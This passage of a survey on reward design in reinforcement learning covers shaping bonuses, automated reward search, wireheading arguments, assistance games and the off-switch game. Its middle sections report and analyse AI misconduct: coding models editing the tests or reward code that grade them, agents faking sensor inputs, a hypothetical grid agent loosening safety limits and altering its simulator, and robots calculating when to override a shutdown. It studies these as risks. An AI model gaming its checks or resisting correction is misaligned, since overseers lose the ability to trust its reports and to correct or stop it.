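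With a reward that matched the designer's own preferences, the agent didn't switch to fishing until its lifetime was about 40,000 steps. But a reward designed for a 25,000-step lifetime would become harmful if the designer ran the agent for longer, because it would keep penalising fish.

These results show that separate rewards can help, but not how often they do. The worlds are tiny, and the researchers built them to illustrate the point. For instance, they chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile.

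### Why a limited agent gains and an unlimited one does not

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute the gains to the agent's limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird sees the worm and learns a model of the grid, but it plans only d steps ahead. The worm can be 8 steps away. With d = 3, the bird often finds no reward in any of its plans and moves at random.

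Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of 1 − 1/c to the reward, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus makes the bird explore the corridors systematically when no worm is within its planning range. They searched for the best weights on worms and bonus at each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so the choice of reward makes no difference. At depth 8 and above, a plain reward for worms gives the best possible behaviour. At some depths in between, a bird with the tuned reward did at least as well as a bird with the plain reward that planned two steps further ahead.

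There is a general reason why changing the reward gains nothing at depth 8. An agent that perfectly maximises the designer's measure already achieves the highest expected score that any behaviour can. A different reward could only change its behaviour, so it couldn't raise that score. Sorg and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but it follows from their definition of an unlimited agent as one that may use any function from histories to actions. Such an agent also doesn't need a bonus for curiosity, because it already explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

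Limits on what the bird can see matter even more. When Singh and colleagues hid the worm until the bird was on its square, a bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. The first bird did so badly because it planned with a model that treated what the bird saw as the whole state, so it kept predicting food where it had eaten before and got stuck. With the best reward the search found, the bird ate about 409. That reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the curiosity bonus, so an action the bird hadn't taken for 100 steps earned about 0.98, more than six times as much as a worm.

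The table shows the long-run results, in worms per step, of three such experiments by Sorg and colleagues. The last column gives the result for a stronger agent without the limit or, in the dark-room experiment, for the best agent that stays out of the room.

| Limit on the agent | What the search could add to the reward | Reward for worms only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
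| It cannot see the worm from a distance | A bonus for actions not taken recently | 0.00001 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| It cannot tell two squares of a dark room apart | A penalty where its model makes errors, and a bonus for rarely tried actions | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Its model assumes that the worm's position doesn't affect movement, but a fan blows away from the worm | The same two additions | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

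The agent with the plain reward kept entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, expecting to emerge on the other. When the reward included a penalty for model errors, the agent learned to go around the room. The best rewards for the last two rows were similar, and each also worked well in the other environment. This suggests that the rewards suited the agent's weakness more than the details of one grid, although two environments are little evidence.

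Sorg and colleagues also experimented with a standard problem in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. Adding the tip's height to the reward sped up learning at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest, and it often helped more than changing the resolution did.

If they are right, the designer cannot choose a reward separately from the other fixed parts. A bird that can see every worm and plan eight steps ahead doesn't need the curiosity bonus, which would lead it to wander when it could be eating. A reward that suits the agent's current limits may therefore need replacing when the agent gets a better sensor or more computation, and Sutton expects computation to keep growing. The designer can instead remove the limit. In the first row of the table, the stronger agent kept track of where the worm could be and ate about 50% more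 worms than the bird with the best reward. Redesigning the reward makes most sense when a better agent is impractical.

### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Changing the reward can also go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for riding in the right direction. Sorg recounts that the agent rode in circles because there was no matching penalty for riding in the wrong direction. It could collect the bonus on one part of each circle and lose nothing on the rest.

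In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. Take a Markov decision process with a discount factor γ below 1. Choose any bounded function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state. For every step from a state s to a state s′, add the bonus

B(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment and the original reward. Adding a bonus of any other form changes which policies are optimal for at least one combination of environment and original reward.

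The proof that these bonuses are safe adds them up along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting. After n steps the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 because Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same. If the task can end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0. Otherwise the leftover term would depend on when and where the agent finished.

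For example, suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to B. From B it can return to A or go on to the goal C, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0.5 at B and 0 at A and C.

| Step | Original reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

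Going straight to the goal returns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without the bonus. A round trip from A to B and back returns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by circling.

If the designer keeps the 0.45 bonus for moving from A to B but drops the two negative bonuses, as in the bicycle reward, going straight to the goal returns 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35. Moving back and forth forever returns 0.45 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.45 / 0.19, or about 2.37, so the best policy never reaches the goal. A bonus below about 0.21 would make the goal the better choice, but the designer would have to know the environment well to be sure of that. The potential-based form is safe without such knowledge.

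Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, give a chess example in which the agent gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and small extra rewards, such as 0.1 for capturing a pawn and 0.5 for capturing a queen. These extras can change the best way to play, since an agent may give up some chance of winning to take more pieces. In the potential-based version, the agent would in effect lose the extras by the end of the game.

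The theorem applies only to optimal policies, not to what an agent learns on the way to one. The bonus is meant to speed up the agent's early learning. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a large class of learners that includes Q-learning, adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to starting with different value estimates. Learning gradually overwrites these starting values, so the effect fades.

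For Singh and colleagues, this makes such bonuses too weak for many limited agents. In the boxes experiment, the effect would have to last through 10,000 steps without food. A bird that cannot see worms needs to keep exploring for its whole life, which a fading bonus cannot bring about. The designer therefore has to choose between a bonus that provably preserves the original goal and one that can make up for a permanent limit. (Some other changes to a reward also leave the best behaviour alone, such as multiplying it by a positive constant.)

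### Innate drives as a designed reward

Psychologists asked a similar question about animals. In the 1940s Clark Hull argued that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or from things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours with no other reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before eating, and will even cross an electrified grid to reach one. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

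Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that animals value exploration because they evolved to, not because they learned to associate it with food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that association. A learned association would also fade if food stopped following exploration, but the appeal of exploring does not fade.

Barto fits this into reinforcement learning by treating the agent as only the part of an animal that learns from reward. Another part of the nervous system produces the reward signal, so all reward signals, including those for food, arise inside the animal. In his view, food and play differ in degree, since eating contributes to reproduction fairly directly and play does so through a longer and less certain chain of causes.

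Evolution and learning can then divide the work. Evolution can build in a reward only for things that stayed useful over many generations, such as the taste of nutritious food. An animal has to learn whatever is stable only within its own lifetime, such as where the food is. The boxes experiment divided the work the same way, since the best reward favoured opening boxes and left the agent to learn where they were. Sorg cites the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who explain the fear of harmless snakes this way. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can kill them before they learn from it, so evolution made them afraid of snakes in general.

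Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed a version of this division for the brain, mainly in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. His Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. It starts without useful knowledge and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and issues the rewards.

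One difficulty for this model is explaining how innate drives can respond to learned ideas. Genes can specify a reward for sweetness because everyone has much the same taste receptors, but they cannot pick out the neurons that will one day represent a friend's admiration, because that representation forms through experience. Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the Learning Subsystem learn to predict the innate reactions, so that a thought alone can trigger one. He has sketched how this might produce compassion and the wish to be liked, but the details remain uncertain.

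In 2025 Byrnes applied the same reasoning to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, in an essay arguing that their proposal has an unsolved technical alignment problem. He agrees that future AI may learn mainly from its own experience, but objects that they say too little about the reward such an agent should have, and that what they do suggest would be dangerous. If the reward depends on users' approval or on signs of their happiness, a capable agent can increase it by deceiving or pressuring people. He thinks human kindness depends on particular innate drives, and that nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent reward function.

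Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection in their essay. They suggest that people could correct a bad reward step by step when it causes concern, much as organisations revise targets that employees exploit, but they admit that this offers no guarantee. Byrnes answers that an agent pursuing its present reward would have a reason to hide the warning signs or prevent the correction. Silver and Sutton's proposal is reasonable as long as people can see what the agent is doing and can change it, but they don't say what reward to give an agent that can prevent this. A capable agent may still have a badly chosen reward if, as Silver and colleagues expect, many different rewards produce the same abilities.

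### Automated search for rewards

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for anyone writing a reward by hand, because agents often learn to collect the rewards for subgoals without reaching the final goal. They found their own rewards by testing every candidate on the final measure, an approach that is practical only for small problems.

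Two less exhaustive methods appeared in 2010. Niekum and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for reward functions that improve learning. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward while the agent was running, in whichever direction improved the designer's score. The rule for making these adjustments stayed fixed during the agent's life.

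Language models later made it possible to search among reward functions written as computer programs. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model writes candidate reward programs for a task and revises them using statistics from training. These statistics can fail to measure what people care about. For example, a four-legged robot rewarded for moving forward may score very well while pulling itself along by its front legs and dragging its hind ones.

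*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) adds video to the search. One language model writes a reward program, a standard algorithm trains a policy on it from scratch, and a second model takes videos of the result and describes what is wrong. ROOT stores every attempt, including failures, in a tree. Three language-model roles then propose, criticise and choose the next change, which may build on an earlier attempt if later ones did worse.

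Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven simulated movement tasks. For a trotting robot dog, it scored 86.8% on a measure that combines staying upright, speed, footfall pattern and smoothness, against 79.6% for Eureka. But in making a four-legged "ant" creep like a spider, it scored 35.5% on a measure of foot contacts, against 54.4% for another rival method, LAPP. ROOT had the best or equal best rating from a video model on all but one task, but those ratings are weaker evidence because a similar model had also guided its search. Human judges preferred its results in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a modest advantage.

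When a program searches for the reward, the designer still fixes the observations, the actions, the training algorithm and the number of candidates to try. (Some researchers search for the learning rule as well.) The designer must also supply the measure for choosing the best reward. In Singh's experiments this was a count of meals, which is easy to state exactly. In ROOT, the real measure is how far the movement differs from what the user had in mind, and Sadikoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the search never evaluates this directly. It relies on a sentence such as "Walk forward with a trot gait" and on a video model's assessment of the result. If that model fails to detect a fault the user would have noticed, the search gets no signal to correct it.

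## The view that reward should count as evidence about the goal

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, think an agent should maximise what its designers had in mind, which it knows only in part. It should treat its reward as evidence about that goal, as people treat a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature. Heating the thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. The agents in Sutton's and Singh's designs maximise the reward signal itself, so a false reward serves their objective as well as a true one.

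Their proposal responds to the danger of tampering. Tampering can mean changing the reward function, as the switch did in the rocks-and-diamonds example, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can also leave the program alone and feed it false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. They don't count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly written reward without interfering with the program or its inputs. They also cite a 1954 experiment in which rats that could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode forgot to eat and sleep.

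### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They placed a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program d to the box. The box applies d to the environment's observation o, and the agent receives d(o). At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

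The four agents compared are variants of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computation, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience. They differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Early observation of a set goal being achieved | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
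| Prediction seeker | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Doesn't use it consistently, because its own program's output teaches it little |

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement learner assigns to there being a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from not using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent would earn the full reward in a world with no box. The first amount is larger when P > 1/(2 − r̄), so doing well at the task delays the switch to using the box but doesn't prevent it. An agent that expects an average of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. At an average of 0.9, it may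 need to be about 91% sure.

The reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact, so it can still see what is happening. This matters if the environment can damage the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, the best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it receives the full reward for as long as its code is intact. They offer these results as arguments and give proofs where they can.

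Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated a similar choice. An agent that planned six steps ahead searched a small grid for a tile that dispensed reward. When a "self-modification" tile came within six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight to it. From then on, everything it perceived was maximally rewarding, and it did nothing useful. Aslanides put the tile there, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't show how easily an agent would find such an opportunity elsewhere.

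The knowledge seeker avoids the box, but it also has no interest in doing a job for anyone.

### Two explanations of the same reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would arrive at something like the delusion box through ordinary reasoning about where its reward comes from. They imagine a device that always displays a correct rating, between 0 and 1, of how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as the reward.

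Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. Its reward may be the number on the device, or it may be the number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. The second hypothesis correctly describes the machinery, so the test will confirm it. The designers cannot prevent this by making the device more accurate, because it is already perfectly accurate.

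The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen restated and defended in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022).

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person does**, so it will think of the camera. Alex Turner and others object that a trained agent need not pursue reward, and so need not wonder where it comes from. Cohen replies that an agent with 50 attempts at an unfamiliar video game has to work out what earns reward. His example is convincing for such games, but an agent might pursue reward there and not elsewhere.
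2. **The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.** Cohen accepts that some designs avoid this, such as an agent whose training keeps it close to imitating people. He expects them to be less capable.
3. **The agent has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.** He grants that a program that has only ever seen chessboards may have one, since "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one that includes a computer and its memory. He doubts that an agent working in the real world would.
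4. **The test is cheap under either hypothesis.** This fails for a myopic agent, meaning one that cares only about the near future.
5. **If nobody can find a theoretical reason why a feat is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.** Cohen's own exception is an agent sealed in a room with its operator until the episode ends.
6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.**

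Assumptions 2 to 4 are about the value of an experiment. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 a step by doing its job and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. The test takes ten steps, so the agent loses at most 6 in reward by running it. If the hypothesis is true, the card raises the reward by 0.4 a step from then on. With a million steps left, the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000, so the test is worthwhile. With only 100 steps left, the expected gain is 0.36 and the agent keeps working. A built-in bias that reduced the probability from 1% to one in a million would also prevent the test, even with a million steps left.

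Under Assumptions 5 and 6, a card in front of a camera leads to disaster. Somebody could remove the card, so the agent has a reason to guard it, and more resources always make the card slightly more secure. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, which summarises the paper, the agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

Cohen estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. He reached this figure by adding up the chances of every route to survival he could think of, and he makes clear that those chances are his personal judgements. The argument is most persuasive for an agent that keeps learning, plans far ahead and deliberately maximises reward. Each of these properties is a design choice or an outcome of training.

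### Models that changed their own tests

Language models that write code now often have access to the tests that grade them, so they can tamper with those tests. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, and it altered that code in 45 of 32,768 trials.

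Rates in ordinary evaluations have been far higher. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. In some of these attempts, it interfered with the code that measured the score. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in under 1% of attempts. METR thought o3 cheated more on the first set because it could see the whole scoring function.

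In *ImpossibleBench* (2026), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version made from real software projects. The models used several methods, including editing the tests, and almost stopped cheating when the researchers hid the tests.

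These results show that trained models sometimes change the measure of success when they have access to it. They are weaker evidence that the models were pursuing reward, as Cohen's agent does. The models were not being trained during the evaluations, so passing a test brought no reward, and a model that had only learned to make tests pass would behave the same way.

### Judging future plans by the present reward function

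The hidden tests kept the measure out of the models' reach, whereas Everitt and colleagues look for agents that would have no reason to tamper even if they could. They extend the example of rocks and diamonds by adding two tiles to the floor. One tile controls the reward for each rock in the goal area, and the other controls the reward for each diamond. Stepping on a tile switches its reward between +1 and −1. The designers want diamonds, but the rewards start reversed, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the rewards.

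An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy in 2007, in which the agent evaluates every plan with its current reward function. The agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at a later step t, and Θₖ and Θₜ are the settings at the current step k and at step t. If it switched the diamond setting and then brought in two rocks and a diamond, it would receive 3 a step, but its current function scores that arrangement at 2 − 1 = 1. Two rocks alone score 2, so the plan with tampering is worse.

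This still leaves open how the agent should treat its own future actions, which will be governed by whatever settings it has at that time. The table compares two answers to this question with two other remedies, which replace the present reward function with an attempt to find the intended one.

| Agent | What it does in the example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its present function and takes into account that a new one would change its later actions | Avoids the user and both tiles, and collects rocks | The designers' ability to correct it |
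| Uses its present function and plans as if it would keep control of all later actions | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds | Consistency and foresight, since it may push rocks in and later have to push them out |
| Treats what the user does as data about the intended reward | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds | Independence from the designer's assumptions about how the data relate to the intended reward |
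| Uses the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds | Some real corrections, if the user wouldn't have made them under that policy |

Everitt and colleagues prove what each agent has no incentive to do, but only under certain conditions. One is that the reward function must not affect the world directly. If other agents could read it, for instance, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate. The last two agents may also have an incentive to seek more information than people would like to give, and might interrogate the user to get it.

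None of this prevents the agent from faking the inputs to the reward function. If it tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera, it gets as much reward under the current function as it would for a real diamond. Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. The agent's model would then include the taped picture and no diamond behind it, so the picture would not be rewarded as a diamond. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

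Cohen rejects this solution, arguing that nobody can write down an accurate model of the real world for an agent to use. Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn the model, but the designer must then write a reward function that correctly interprets whatever beliefs the agent learns. If those beliefs are millions of numbers inside a neural network, writing that function may be as hard as the original problem.

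### Assistance games

Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan turned the idea of learning the intended reward into a game in 2016. They first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and such games are now usually called assistance games. The players are a human and a robot, and both have the same reward function,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible θ, and revises it as it watches the human. It never receives the reward as a signal, and so has no signal to falsify.

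Their paper gives an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. First the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human acted alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1. But if she did that with the robot, it would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, a robot that understands her hint makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

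The human therefore does better by teaching than by demonstrating what she would do on her own. Both players have to know that she is teaching, because a robot that mistook her one paperclip and one staple for an ordinary demonstration might misjudge her preferences.

### A reward function as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to a reward function that a designer has written by hand. The designer wrote it with certain situations in mind, so the robot should treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations, and remain uncertain about others. By Bayes' rule, if w̃ is the written reward and w a candidate for the true one,

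P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) P(w)

The term P(w̃ | w) is large if a robot that followed w̃ in the training environment would have behaved well by the standard of w.

In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will travel over dirt and grass to reach a target, and never thinks of lava. No lava appears in training, so any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore contains no information about lava.

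Suppose the target is worth 20, each step costs 1, and the robot can reach the target in five steps by crossing one square of lava or in nine by walking round it. A robot that took the written reward literally would count the lava as 0 and cross it, for 15 points against 11. If the robot instead thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, crossing is worth 5, 15 or 25. The average is still 15, so uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. The robot also has to be cautious, for instance by choosing the plan with the best worst case, which is the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added caution of this kind, and their robots avoided lava much more often than robots that took the reward literally. But a robot that avoids everything its designer forgot to mention will also miss things the designer would have liked.

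### The off-switch game

In another 2016 paper, the same four researchers asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person knows U and permits the action only if U is positive. The robot should wait because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

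The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the larger of the expected values of acting and switching off. The inequality holds because choosing after U is known is never worse on average than choosing before.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −12 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 3.6 = 3.4. Waiting is worth 7, since the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The off switch is therefore worth 3.6 to the robot, so the robot has a reason to protect it.

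Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, objected that this reason disappears as the robot learns. Once it has learned all it can from people, their orders give it no new information. The example supports his objection if people sometimes make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 7 − 10.6ε, and the robot should wait as long as ε is below about 34%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.78 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.02ε, so it should wait only if the person errs less than about 1.2% of the time. If the person errs 5% of the time, the robot acts without asking. If the person pressed the switch anyway, the robot would raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 16%. It would still expect the action to be worth about 6.5, and would ignore the switch if it could.

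Russell replies that a robot that is certain for good reasons is usually right, so it does little harm by overruling the person. Smitha Milli and colleagues supported this in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), finding that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows every order.

The reply depends on the robot's confidence being justified. In 2018, Ryan Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, suppose the action is worth −12, but the robot is 99% sure of the opposite because its model leaves out something the person cares about. It makes the same calculation and overrides her even though she is right. If the prior gives the true θ a probability of 0, no evidence can correct it, because Bayes'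 rule multiplies by the prior.

Milli and colleagues suggest that robots could detect some of these errors by checking how well their model explains people's orders, and that they should lean towards obedience. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify than on the whole prior being right. His proposal would protect people from more kinds of error, but it gives up the original attraction of the off-switch game, which was that obedience follows from the robot's own goal without a separate rule.

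### The prior and the rule of inference

The designer of an assistance game does not have to fix the goal, but must fix the set of possible goals, their prior probabilities and the rule for interpreting what people do. Inverse reward design also needs a fixed attitude to risk.

The robot cannot learn the rule of inference from experience, as it learns how doors work. Everitt and colleagues point out that it never observes the true reward, so it cannot check its interpretations. A common rule is that people usually choose what is best for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot establish such a rule. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate tea and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations fit all her orders, and a preference for simpler explanations doesn't reliably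 select the sensible one.

Cohen and colleagues also apply their camera argument to assistance games. The robot learns through sensors what the human did, so it may suspect that its goal concerns the recorded actions, not the human's wishes. A designer can rule this out by stipulating that θ belongs to the human and that the recording is only evidence. Whether the stipulation works depends on the robot's model of how recordings are produced, including those it has tampered with. The usual rule for interpreting people assumes that the data came from a person's free choice, so it doesn't cover tampering.

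### How much a designer would have to specify in advance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about designers who instead fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment. The result covers both rewards written in code and rewards that a model learns from human ratings.

The true reward r* describes what the designer wants, and the agent maximises a proxy r̂. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first acts without any information about its environment or the designer's wishes, and does little harm. An example is a robot that falls over because a random neural network controls it. The second understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to anything people want. It does a great deal of harm because it may rearrange the world to get that reward. A catastrophe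 is an expected result below some threshold v, which lies between the expected results of these two agents.

The theorem states that a highly capable agent avoids catastrophe only if r̂ contains at least this many bits of information about r*:

(1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. q is slightly above the average result of maximising an unrelated reward. D(v ‖ q) measures how far v is from q, and equals v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

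The result has four main assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent achieves it.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it reflects the actual environment only as far as the designer's wishes do.
- What the designer wants is independent of what turns out to be attainable.
- The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

The bound becomes large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and must provide for all of them. If v is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If each outcome is attainable in only one in a billion environments, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a company could easily supply. For a coding agent, though, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify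 millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that the requirement is prohibitive depends on these rough estimates as well as on the theorem.

The fourth assumption is the least realistic, because a person who dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all of them, and a learned reward can generalise from a few examples. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Its bound has the same form, with p now the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

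They illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could change the reward to forbid this, but only after somebody had thought of it. An agent that acted at random would be harmless, because it couldn't get its changes accepted. Consistent with this, a third theorem shows that a limited agent can do better than the ignorant baseline even with a very crude proxy, provided its designers keep it close enough to harmless behaviour.

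The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that keeps learning what people want. In the simplest case Marklund and colleagues consider, outcomes fall into L equally likely groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. A designer who writes the reward in advance has to supply information about all L groups. If the agent could first discover which group was attainable and then ask about that one, the same calculation would give a bound L times smaller. This assumes that the agent asks before it does any harm and that it doesn't influence the answers. Marklund and colleagues propose continually updating the reward as one way to reduce the risk, but it's not yet known under what conditions this would prevent a catastrophe.

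## The view that almost every part should be open to change

If designers keep updating an agent's reward, as Marklund and colleagues suggest, people still have to decide on each update. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Jeff Clune and others who work on open-ended learning would leave almost every part of an agent to an automatic search, including the learning rule, the training tasks and sometimes the program that runs the search. People would supply a starting point and a way to tell whether a change is an improvement.

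### Hand-designed parts and learned ones

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) bases the case for this view on the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers first tried to program whole systems by hand, then designed only the features by hand, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computation for networks to learn the features too, and the results improved. Clune expects the machinery of machine learning to go from hand-designed to learned in the same way. By 2019, automatic searches had already found network architectures that beat hand-designed ones on two standard image-recognition tests, CIFAR and ImageNet.

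Sutton drew a similar lesson from this history, but Clune applies it to more parts. Clune's list of things a search might discover includes value functions, options, world models and planning algorithms, all of which Sutton builds into the design of OaK. Clune also doubts that people could assemble so many parts by hand. In a design with 100 components, there are 4,950 pairs whose members might interfere with each other, and the most ambitious efforts he cites combined only about six to thirteen components.

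Clune also argues that the approach has already worked once. Evolution is a simple algorithm, and it produced the human mind without anyone designing the parts. But evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, as Clune says, so its success doesn't show that the approach can work with less.

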